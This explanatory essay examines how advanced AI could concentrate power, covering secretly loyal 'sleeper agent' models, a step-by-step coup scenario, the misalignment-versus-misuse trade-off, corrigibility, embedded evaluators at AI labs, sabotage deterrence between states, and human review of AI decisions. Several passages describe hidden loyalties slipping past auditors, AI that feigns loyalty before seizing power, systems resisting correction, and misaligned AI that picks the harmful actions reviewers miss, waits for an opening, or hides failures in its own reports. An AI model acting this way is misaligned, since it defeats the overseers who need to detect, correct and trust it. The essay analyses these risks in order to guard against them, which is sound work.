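One way to concentrate power is for institutions to openly deploy AI that is loyal to one leader. An army might buy robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone settling what they should do when the two conflict. Davidson told AXRP that under current US law, it might be completely legal to program military robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief. Legislators and the press would probably scrutinise such a purchase, but they might not prevail. The head of state has a legitimate claim to command the army, a war could rush the decision, and it is hard to specify what a robot should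 do in a constitutional crisis when two authorities disagree about the law.

The second is hidden loyalty, where a system appears to serve an institution but works for somebody else. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Adding a hidden loyalty to a leading model today would take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice. Both obstacles weaken as AI takes over the work of building AI. If AI systems eventually did all of that work, an executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could make its successors loyal too.

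Methods for detecting hidden loyalties will also improve, and Forethought doesn't assume that hiding one is inherently easier than finding it. It worries that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit, or will not see the training data and the model's internals.

The third risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, one company could run 1 to 10 billion copies, which would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people because they would run without breaks. If these abilities were widely shared, different groups could keep each other in check. But companies already keep their best models to themselves for months, and they have good reasons not to release a model that can design weapons. A chief executive could cite productivity to demand unmonitored access, and a head of state could cite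 national security. The danger would be smaller, but still present, if several companies had similar models, and greater if those companies were merged into one project.

The three factors reinforce each other. Openly loyal AI researchers can insert hidden loyalties, and a leader with exclusive access to the best AI can ask it how to get loyal systems into the army.

### A coup from start to finish

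One of Forethought's scenarios combines all three. The table follows it step by step and adds the people who could have stopped it.

| What happens | Who could refuse | Why they don't |
|---|---|---|
| A government puts all advanced AI development under one director | Legislators and rival developers | They fear a foreign competitor |
| The director replaces researchers with AI that answers only to the director | Researchers, who could protest or alert the press | They lose their jobs one by one |
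| The director orders the AI to build a hidden loyalty into all later systems | Engineers who write and review the code | AI now writes and reviews it |
| Outside bodies test the systems | Testers, who could withhold approval | Their own AI is too weak to find the loyalty |
| The army buys drones, tanks and communications that run on these systems | Officers, who could insist on several suppliers | Nobody else's systems are nearly as good |
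| In a political crisis, robots surround the seat of government on the director's orders | Soldiers, who could stay in their barracks | The robots don't need them |

In an ordinary coup, soldiers can refuse when they receive a plainly illegal order. In this scenario, people have to refuse during the first five steps, before the director has done anything that looks like a coup. Nobody else will realise what is at stake at that point, and even the people who object may not, such as a researcher who doesn't want to lose a job to a machine or an officer who wants a second supplier at twice the price.

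This path requires many things to go right for the director. The director's AI has to be far ahead of everyone else's, its loyalty to the director has to go undetected in every test, and a cautious military has to hand over much of its fighting to machines. Building robots also takes time. Kokotajlo expects superintelligent AI to learn to operate them very quickly, but he told Rodriguez that producing enough of them would be more of a bottleneck.

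An executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on their own power one at a time, requires fewer of these assumptions. Davidson's best example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades. Today, such a leader needs a broad coalition and an ideology that can hold it together. With loyal AI in the civil service, the leader could enforce laws selectively against opponents and watch far more people, without relying on officials who might leak or resign. Superhuman political advice would also help if the opposition had nothing comparable. This route requires no robots, so it is probably the more urgent of the two.

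Forethought's remedies are mostly meant to restore the opportunities for people to refuse that obedient AI removes. Separate human teams would control different stages of AI development, and companies would log what their staff ask internal models to do. Companies would also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that others could check for tampering. Armies would buy from several suppliers whose systems come from different AI developers, and no single person could command enough machines to seize power. A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards, but many leaders may be opportunists who would take power if it were easy and would not spend years dismantling obstacles.

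### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

Making AI less obedient might limit the concentration of power, but it would also weaken a defence against AI takeover. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this conflict. A very powerful system that does not share its designers' goals has reasons to gain power at people's expense, as in Carlsmith's argument. If the system does share their goals, the designers have a tool strong enough to dominate everyone else. Designers cannot carry out a long plan with a system they don't control, so the danger that they will dominate others grows as the danger of AI takeover shrinks.

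Let t be the amount by which obedience training lowers the chance of an AI takeover, and m the amount by which it raises the chance that some person or group seizes power. The training is worthwhile if

t × (harm of AI takeover) > m × (harm of human takeover).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training cuts the chance of AI takeover from 20% to 5% and raises the chance of human takeover from 5% to 15%. Then t, the fall in AI takeover risk, is 15 points and m, the rise in human takeover risk, is 10, so the training makes things better unless a human takeover is more than 1.5 times as bad as an AI takeover. If many people can command the system and m rises to 30 points, the training does more harm than good unless a human takeover is less than half as bad as an AI takeover. Whether the training helps therefore depends on who can command the system as well as on the technology.

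Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the trade-off follows from the meaning of "alignment". They distinguish static alignment, in which an AI's goals match its controllers' current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which the AI's goals change whenever the controllers' goals do. A ruler needs dynamic alignment for a plan with many steps, since the orders will change along the way. Static alignment is less useful to the ruler but more likely to turn into misalignment as people's goals change. Partly successful alignment could combine the dangers of misuse and misalignment if a system were controllable enough for one catastrophic attack but not reliable enough to be safe.

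They find the trade-off quite plausible in practice, because today's alignment methods work for almost any goal. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and someone with other aims can supply different ratings. The inventors of constitutional AI, in which a model learns from another model's feedback, acknowledged that it also makes "pernicious systems" easier to train. A small amount of further training can undo a model's good behaviour. Ordinary users can only try to trick a model with prompts, but its designers and anyone who steals or downloads its weights can change it at will.

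This evidence comes from a few methods and from language models that are weak by the standards of late 2026. Research on robustness may avoid the conflict. It tries to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, which makes the model harder to misuse without giving anyone a new way to steer it. But a very stable model with bad goals would also be hard to redirect.

### Whether broadly aligned AI escapes the trade-off

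Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that broadly aligned AI would, in principle, solve the problem. An AI aligned with one group may harm anyone outside it, but if the group includes everyone whose interests matter morally, there is no one outside it to harm.

The solution is less secure in practice, because the people who train the AI can change the group. A broadly aligned system would refuse to help its company's chief executive stage a coup, but the chief executive might be able to retrain it or use a version without safeguards. Forethought notes that companies keep such "helpful-only" versions for internal work. Broad alignment therefore protects against people who can only give the system orders, but it gives little protection against someone who can alter the system unless other people guard the training process.

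A system could protect itself by resisting changes to its goals, but this would make it harder to correct, which is the main objection to AI that may refuse its controller. AI safety researchers often aim for corrigibility, which means that people can correct, retrain or switch off a system. A corrigible system lets its developers fix a mistake in its values, but it also lets a dictator replace those values. A system that resists the dictator may also resist the developers, because it can't be sure which of them it is dealing with, and it may be wrong about its own values.

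Designers could allow AI systems to refuse orders but not to resist people's control. A system would decline to join a coup, say so openly, and let people retrain it or shut it down. This keeps it correctable and forces a would-be dictator to take an extra step that colleagues may notice. But systems that only refuse might not stop a coup carried out by other systems. Davidson told AXRP that 10% of AI systems could be enough if they were secretly loyal and the other 90% responded to a constitutional crisis by doing nothing.

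Forethought proposes that AI systems alert several independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. This seems better than having the AI stand aside or fight back, since it leaves the decision to people and does not require the AI to win a fight. It works only if the people who receive the alert still have some power. False alarms would also be a problem, because early steps towards a coup can look like ordinary lobbying or security work.

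Broad alignment may still be a worthwhile aim, because most people who might want to misuse AI don't have access to the training process, and broad alignment would stop them. The trade-off remains for the few who do have access.

### Human takeover compared with AI takeover

How obedient AI should be depends partly on whether a human or an AI would be the worse ruler. One reason to prefer a human ruler is that a dictator needs air, food and a habitable planet, and would probably want at least some other people around. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that people can live well only under very specific conditions, so most goals a misaligned AI might have would be bad for us. Kokotajlo thinks the default path leads to AI takeover and human extinction.

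A human ruler might be worse than an indifferent AI because humans can be malicious. An AI that cares only about its own project has no obvious reason to keep people alive to torment them, whereas some human rulers have wanted to punish and humiliate their enemies. People who seize absolute power are also unlikely to be typical of humanity, since the attempt attracts the ruthless. Forethought warns that a ruler with obedient AI could replace everyone, including close allies, and then commit atrocities with nobody left to object. Past dictators all depended on subordinates, so they are an uncertain guide to how such a ruler would behave, and perhaps too favourable a one.

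Whether a human ruler would be better than a misaligned AI depends heavily on how bad the worst ruler would be, as a rough calculation shows. Let extinction be worth 0 and a good future 100. Suppose a misaligned AI would cause extinction, while a human ruler would provide a tolerable life worth 40 with probability 0.7 and a cruel regime worth −x with probability 0.3. Human rule is then worth 28 − 0.3x on average, which is better than extinction unless x is above about 93, where the cruel regime is almost as bad as the good future is good. These numbers are guesses, and raising the probability of cruelty to 0.6 lowers the threshold to about 27.

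Takeover by AI might also be less deadly than the calculation assumes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung allow that some misaligned systems might seek less power, either because their goals have a natural end or because they act on habits that fit particular situations instead of pursuing one goal without limit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still consider it far too dangerous to rely on this, and compare the situation to learning that superintelligent aliens with unknown intentions are on their way to Earth.

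Human rule therefore looks better than AI rule for survival, but it may carry a greater risk of deliberate cruelty. Either might last indefinitely. Human rule could also give way to AI rule, because a coup leader might rely on AI that only pretends to be loyal. Forethought expects that such a coup might well succeed at first, until the AI took power for itself. Someone who considers human rule the lesser evil therefore still has to be confident that the AI is really obedient.

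### The checks in place in 2026

Some measures reduce both dangers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list slower races, clear liability for harm, and compulsory risk assessments by outsiders with thorough access. In 2026, the closest thing to such assessments is the embedded evaluator, an outside researcher who works inside an AI company. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

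Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work with "employee-like" access. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can comment publicly on whether the redactions are justified.

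OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, lists four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project that examines whether models try to subvert the systems that control them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also finds the pilot much more restrictive.

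| Evaluator | Access | What the company can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Preset categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions; what employees say, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
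| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected internal tests | Non-public information; all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Both OpenAI assessors can explain publicly how the restrictions affect their conclusions. Mowshowitz also quotes a rule that OpenAI may not remove one of Apollo's findings simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above the company's management will see the findings that are withheld from the public.

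The written terms of an assessment may not determine how much evaluators see. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. If Apollo is right, it may be unable to say whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, describes how both labs sought significant influence over publication because they were concerned about trade secrets.

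Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but those examiners have legal authority.

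METR's first results give this criticism some support. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research speed used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. For its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR worked under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. But METR took no payment for the assessment and disclosed the redactions. It also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold, so an evaluator like this can embarrass a company even though it has no power to stop one.

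The evaluators mainly look for AI that works against its developer, but a coup by the developer's leadership would use AI that obeys those leaders. Apollo tests whether models covertly defy their developers' intentions, and a model secretly loyal to the chief executive might pass because it would be doing what one of its developers intended. The evaluators in Amodei's original commitment would also examine how a company trains its models, and training is when a hidden loyalty would be introduced. METR therefore has a chance of finding one at Anthropic, if it looks for one and the relevant people let it see the code and data.

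Exclusive access is a larger gap. Outsiders would need to know who in a company uses the strongest internal models, for what purpose and with how much computing power to detect it. The aims OpenAI has announced for its pilot do not include this, and Transluce could not publish results about an internal-only model even if it found something alarming. Evaluators at AI companies also do not see what governments do with the systems they buy. If a head of state replaced officials and soldiers with loyal AI, this would happen in ministries and barracks, where these agreements give METR and Apollo no access.

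## Many controllers with obedient AI: bargaining, war and misuse

In Forethought's coup scenario, the director succeeds because nobody else has AI of similar strength. If several governments and companies had such AI, each could resist a takeover by the others. But obedient AI would also carry out attacks its controller ordered, so war could break out without any AI system malfunctioning.

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rivals can usually do better by making a deal. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each would win a war with probability 0.5, and the fighting would do 20 worth of damage to each. Each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from a war, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than 30. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that states may still fight for reasons that include unenforceable promises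 and private information. Advanced AI could make both problems worse.

### Fear of a rival's coming advantage

A state may attack because it expects to be much weaker later. Call the two states A and B, and suppose A's AI research will soon raise its chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.9. If they wait and then make a deal, the split will probably reflect their strength at that point, so B can expect about 10. Attacking now is worth 30. In general, B does better by attacking now if

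(p_now − p_later) × V > c,

where p_now and p_later are B's chances of winning, V is the value in dispute and c is what the war costs B. Here the left side is 40 and the right side is 20.

A loses from this war too, since it also ends up with 30 on average. Both would be better off if A promised B 40 whatever happened and kept 60 for itself. But once A is dominant it could take 90, and B knows this. B may therefore attack even if A intends to keep its word.

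Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* applies this problem to the United States and China. Almost no promise the US made before gaining a decisive strategic advantage would bind it afterwards, because the usual international pressures would no longer work. One possible exception is a promise built into the AI, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any successor without the same rule. That AI would no longer be simply obedient, and the US may not want to constrain itself so tightly. China might be more reassured by the harm a confrontation could do to even a dominant US, which could lose trade, or a few cities if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived.

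Governments have considered preventive attacks before. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and that the US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so a coming shift in power does not make war inevitable. In the example, B would wait if its losses from war were 50 instead of 20.

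### Private information

Rivals may also fight because one of them knows something the other doesn't. Suppose A and B are bargaining over a prize worth 100, and only A knows whether it has a secret cyberweapon. A would win a war with probability 0.8 if it has the weapon and 0.5 if it doesn't, and war costs each side 10. A will therefore accept no less than 70 with the weapon and no less than 40 without it.

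B thinks there is a 30% chance that the weapon exists. If B offers 70, A always accepts and B keeps 30. If B offers 40, B keeps 60 if there is no weapon, but if there is one, B fights a war that is worth 10 to it. The low offer is worth an average of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45 to B, so B makes it and accepts a 30% risk of war.

A can't fix this by announcing that it has the weapon, because it would say the same if it were bluffing. A could prove it by showing B the software flaw that the weapon exploits, but B could then repair the flaw. Secret internal AI models create similar uncertainty about much more than one weapon.

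### Catastrophic misuse by one small actor

Deals and threats work only on people who want to keep what they have. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that with AI's help, a similar group could do far more damage, for instance by designing a pathogen that spreads by itself.

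Let q be the chance that a given controller causes a catastrophe in a given year, and n the number of controllers. If they act independently, the chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − q)^n, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

The probability q is the chance that a controller makes an attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. The table uses an assumed rate of one attempt per 1,000 controllers each year.

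| Chance that an attempt succeeds | q | 10 controllers | 1,000 controllers | 100,000 controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 39% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 0.005% | 0.05% | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 0.05% | 0.00005% | 0.0005% | 0.05% | 4.9% |

With 1,000 controllers, the yearly risk falls from 39% to 4.9% if defences stop 95% of attempts instead of 50%. If the number of controllers then grows a hundredfold, the share of attempts that get through must fall to a hundredth of what it was to keep the risk the same.

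The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a method that works for one attacker will probably work for others, and a failed attack may prompt everyone to improve their defences. The share of controllers who attempt an attack may also rise as access spreads, since the first to have access are likely to be governments and large companies with a lot to lose.

Defence can lower q more against some weapons than others. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biology, because a pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure. Software is easier to defend if its makers update it often, as with the Chrome browser. Power grids and water systems are harder to defend, because operators can't always shut them down for repairs and some of their software comes from companies that no longer exist. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)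 describes an open letter from August in which more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

Developers can also check who their customers are and block dangerous requests, and companies that make DNA can screen orders for known pathogens. These measures lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. Keeping model weights secret and tracking AI chips lower n instead. Neither lasts indefinitely, because open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that restricting access mainly gives society time to build more durable defences.

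### Deterrence by sabotage

For rival states, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a different remedy. They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. A superintelligence project threatens other states because the state running it could use the AI to dominate them, or could lose control of the AI, which might then dominate everyone. A government that expects others to sabotage its project has less reason to start one.

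The possible attacks form a ladder:

1. Spies read developers' messages and learn what they are building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt training data or model weights, or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre or its power supply.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

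Hendrycks and colleagues think it is much easier to sabotage a project than to protect it. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still damage it. They therefore think superpowers are already in a MAIM standoff. They say they are not advocating attacks, and they concentrate on keeping the standoff stable. States would make clear which actions lead to which responses, build data centres far from cities, keep chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, and allow inspections so that data centres running ordinary chatbots are not bombed by mistake. The standoff would give states time to negotiate, and they might eventually develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision.

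An actor loses much less by carrying out sabotage than by fighting a war, which makes the threat of sabotage more believable. But it may also lead the actor to attack projects that would never have led to domination. By the inequality for preventive war, if B loses only 5 by carrying out sabotage, it gains by preventing any shift in power worth more than 5.

### Objections on detection, red lines and escalation

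Sabotage deters a project only if rivals can notice dangerous progress and stop it in time. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies this as a key assumption of any plan to police AI by threatening data centres. A breakthrough in algorithms might not be visible from outside. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so China could have good spies and still misjudge what they report.

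Hendrycks and colleagues consider espionage easy, since one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most companies. Delaney also expects the decisive phase of AI progress to last months or years, which would give rivals time to react. These replies give more reason to think that a state could follow a rival's work than that it would understand where the work was heading. They also hold only if security stays imperfect. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends protecting AI projects against well-funded terrorists but not against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A state that can break in to spy on a project or sabotage it can probably also steal the model.

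Another objection is that AI has no obvious red line. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that under mutual assured destruction, everyone knows a nuclear attack calls for a response. But AI capability grows gradually, and Delaney notes that a country could enlarge its training runs in steps that are each too small to provoke an attack.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal against its critics. Delaney's review, which draws partly on that defence, gives two answers to the objection that red lines are unclear. The first is that ambiguity can deter too. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is probably more careful as a result. The second is that rivals can show where their limits are by starting with small attacks. But a small attack communicates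 a limit only if the victim recognises it as an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, which hides the cause, and a developer who blames a bug will start the run again.

The most serious risk is that sabotage leads to war. Data centres support the economy and the armed forces, so the victim may see an attack on one as the start of a larger attack. The original proposal includes three measures to reduce this risk: remote sites for data centres, an agreed escalation ladder and a preference for cyberattacks. These would help if the attack were limited and both governments were calm, but less if the US had publicly promised to retaliate or was already fighting China over Taiwan.

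Delaney estimates how likely the whole mechanism is to work with the US in the lead:

- There is a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US develops superintelligence alone.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China carries out attacks that delay US development by at least six months.
- If it does, there is a 60% chance that the US backs down rather than risk a world war.

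Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The figures are personal judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. It would be 51% if each step were 80% likely, and 12.5% if each were 50% likely. The remaining cases include outcomes as different as China never seeing a reason to attack and the US answering an attack with escalation.

### What people gain from having many controllers

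Weaker controllers can protect themselves by forming coalitions. If five states hold 30%, 20%, 20%, 15% and 15% of the world's AI capability, the other four together are stronger than the strongest state, at least if their strength adds up. But the strongest could offer the two 20% states a share of the winnings and form a coalition with 70%. Whether the other four can prevent this depends on whether they trust each other's promises.

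People can also leave. A researcher who objects to one company's plans can join another, customers can change suppliers, and citizens can sometimes emigrate. This gives controllers a reason to treat them well, at least until AI can replace them.

Rivals have a motive to expose each other's plots, and with comparable AI they may find a secret weapons project that a controller's own auditors would miss. The misuse formula also applies to detection, where having more actors helps protect people. If each of five rivals has an independent 30% chance of discovering a plot, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%.

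AI could also make agreements easier to verify. Governments are reluctant to let human inspectors into data centres because they might learn or leak secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine code on site and report only whether the facility complies. In the secret cyberweapon example, such an inspector could confirm that the weapon exists without revealing the flaw. B would then avoid war by offering 70 if the weapon exists and 40 if it doesn't. Both sides would have to be sure that the inspector had no hidden loyalty. Inspection can reveal a broken promise while other states are still strong enough to respond, but it cannot force a dominant state to keep its promises.

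### How many controllers of superintelligence the world could survive

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay from an online forum, presents the pessimistic case. The people in charge of the first AGI will probably make it follow their orders. They could use it for a "pivotal act", a drastic step that prevents anyone else from building AGI, but this would be risky and perhaps bloody. If they don't, more and more people will control AI that can improve itself. Any of them could tell it to hide, build factories underground or in space, and develop a weapon that nobody can stop. Whoever attacks first probably wins, so even controllers who want peace have a reason to strike first. The essay concludes that the world might survive a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, but not indefinitely. It compares this with nuclear weapons, which the world has survived so far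 while only nine states have them.

The argument depends on a weapon that meets two conditions, which the essay quotes from Eli Tyre: it must give the advantage to either attackers or the more intelligent side, and someone must be able to develop and use it cheaply or quietly. Tyre finds this plausible because attackers will look for whichever weapon fits. Delaney, however, doubts that even an early superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear arsenal. Governments can keep their launch systems off every network, and an attempt to disable the missiles physically might leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. The risk of retaliation would deter most governments, though perhaps not a controller that cared little about its own population.

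The misuse formula helps show what "not indefinitely" requires. Suppose each controller has a 0.1% chance per year of starting a war that ends civilisation. The risk over 50 years is 1 − 0.999^250, or 22%, with five controllers and 99.3% with 100. Even with five, such a war is almost certain within 1,000 years. These figures assume a constant yearly risk. If better defences and inspections halve it every ten years, the total risk from five controllers never exceeds about 10%. The optimistic case therefore depends on steadily reducing the risk, and having few controllers helps mainly by allowing more time to do so.

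### The dispute over AI findings in cryptography

In 2026, AI companies had to decide how widely to share discoveries that could help attackers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed later discoveries that did affect some cryptography in current use, though with no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

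Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The companies cited this argument in their statement, so Goldwasser disagrees more sharply with the US National Security Agency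 (NSA) than with them.

Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused research on AI-powered cryptography at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). The agency was also considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at any significant finding. VandeHei says that it is unclear whether every company paused and that some officials feared China could steal the work (*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, 2026). The NSA has disputed these accounts, Barrett reports (*NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026). Sam Altman thinks the government is right to make such decisions. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research anyway, because there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

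The evidence supports Goldwasser and Soghoian's view on containment, since two companies found weaknesses independently. If five other groups each had a 20% chance of finding the same weakness within a year, the chance that at least one would is 67%. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If the gap is the same in cryptography, the pause has used up about two thirds of it.

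Restricting access to a finding still reduces the number of people who can misuse it in the meantime, which is worthwhile if defenders use the time. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to these in the first half of 2027. Secrecy makes the move harder for everyone else. Soghoian (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026) complains that neither the companies nor the government will name the affected algorithms, which leaves engineers to rely on hints, and worries that hurried upgrades will take important systems down. Giving the NSA a first look would also give the US government time to exploit a weakness before its rivals could repair it, and those rivals could not check whether it had.

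## What human approval of AI decisions can and cannot prevent

A government that fears its AI systems might start a war, or help a small group do great damage, can require a person to approve every important decision. The European Union's AI Act already requires effective human oversight, including the ability to override a system's output, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). How much human approval helps depends on how often the system is wrong, how well people notice its errors, and whether it is trying to evade their review.

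### What a person adds

The most familiar reason for having a human reviewer is to catch mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong account. A person can also refuse an unlawful order. Such refusals are a barrier to coups, and replacing people with obedient AI removes it. Making the AI more accurate does not restore that barrier, because a system can carry out an illegal instruction without error.

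A person who approves a decision can also carry responsibility for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two conditions for this: the system must respond to human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to someone who understood the system and could influence it. Approval by a clerk who has ten seconds per case and gets into trouble for refusing does not meet these conditions. The clerk's signature gives victims someone to blame but doesn't make the decision safer.

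Human approval also slows events down. Suppose the AI systems of two states respond to each other's cyberattacks with escalating attacks of their own. If each response takes a second, ten responses take ten seconds. If an officer takes half an hour to approve each one, they take about five hours, which gives the two governments time to talk. The delay helps even if the officers approve every response. But a state that waits half an hour while its rival doesn't may lose the network it was trying to protect.

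### A test for catching errors

Let e be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, d the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of good decisions that they wrongly overturn. Review improves the results if

e × d > (1 − e) × f + c,

where c is the cost of a review, measured as a fraction of the cost of one wrong decision. The table assumes that reviewers catch 60% of errors and overturn 2% of good decisions. It leaves out c, and the figures are percentage points of all decisions.

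| AI's error rate | Errors caught | Good decisions overturned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 3.2% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 2.0 | −1.4 |

If the AI alone gets 1% of decisions wrong, adding the reviewers raises the error rate to 2.4%. To reduce errors, the reviewers would have to overturn fewer than about 0.6% of good decisions. Reviewers therefore have to become more accurate as AI improves to remain useful. If c is half a percentage point, the AI error rate at which review breaks even rises from 3.2% to 4%.

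### Rare catastrophes

The simple test treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing an error does H times as much harm as overturning a good decision, the left side becomes e × d × H. With a 1% error rate, review is worthwhile when H is above 3.3, not counting the cost of the review itself.

For a catastrophe, H may be in the millions. Suppose an AI system approves orders for synthetic DNA, and one in every million orders it approves could start a pandemic. If reviewers are as accurate as before, then for every million orders they check, they stop 0.6 dangerous ones on average and reject 20,000 harmless ones. Most people would accept that trade, even though the reviewers make far more mistakes than they prevent.

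Even so, review leaves a lot of risk. If reviewers catch 60% of dangerous orders, the chance that at least one gets through in a million orders falls from 63% to 33%. That catch rate is optimistic, because someone who reads 200 orders a day, 220 days a year, would see a dangerous one about every 23 years and so get no practice at catching them. The employer also cannot measure the catch rate from real cases, although it could plant fake dangerous orders to test reviewers.

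### AI that tries to pass review

The test also assumes that errors are accidental. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of one kind of harmful action and 30% of another. If accidents are evenly split between the two kinds, reviewers catch 60% overall. A misaligned system that can predict which kind reviewers miss more often will choose only that kind, which lowers the catch rate to 30%.

An AI system can also behave well until it has an opportunity to misbehave that is worth taking. If it makes no mistakes for two years, its measured error rate is zero, and by the simple test its controller should stop reviewing it. The reviewer may also depend on the system's own account of its actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures.

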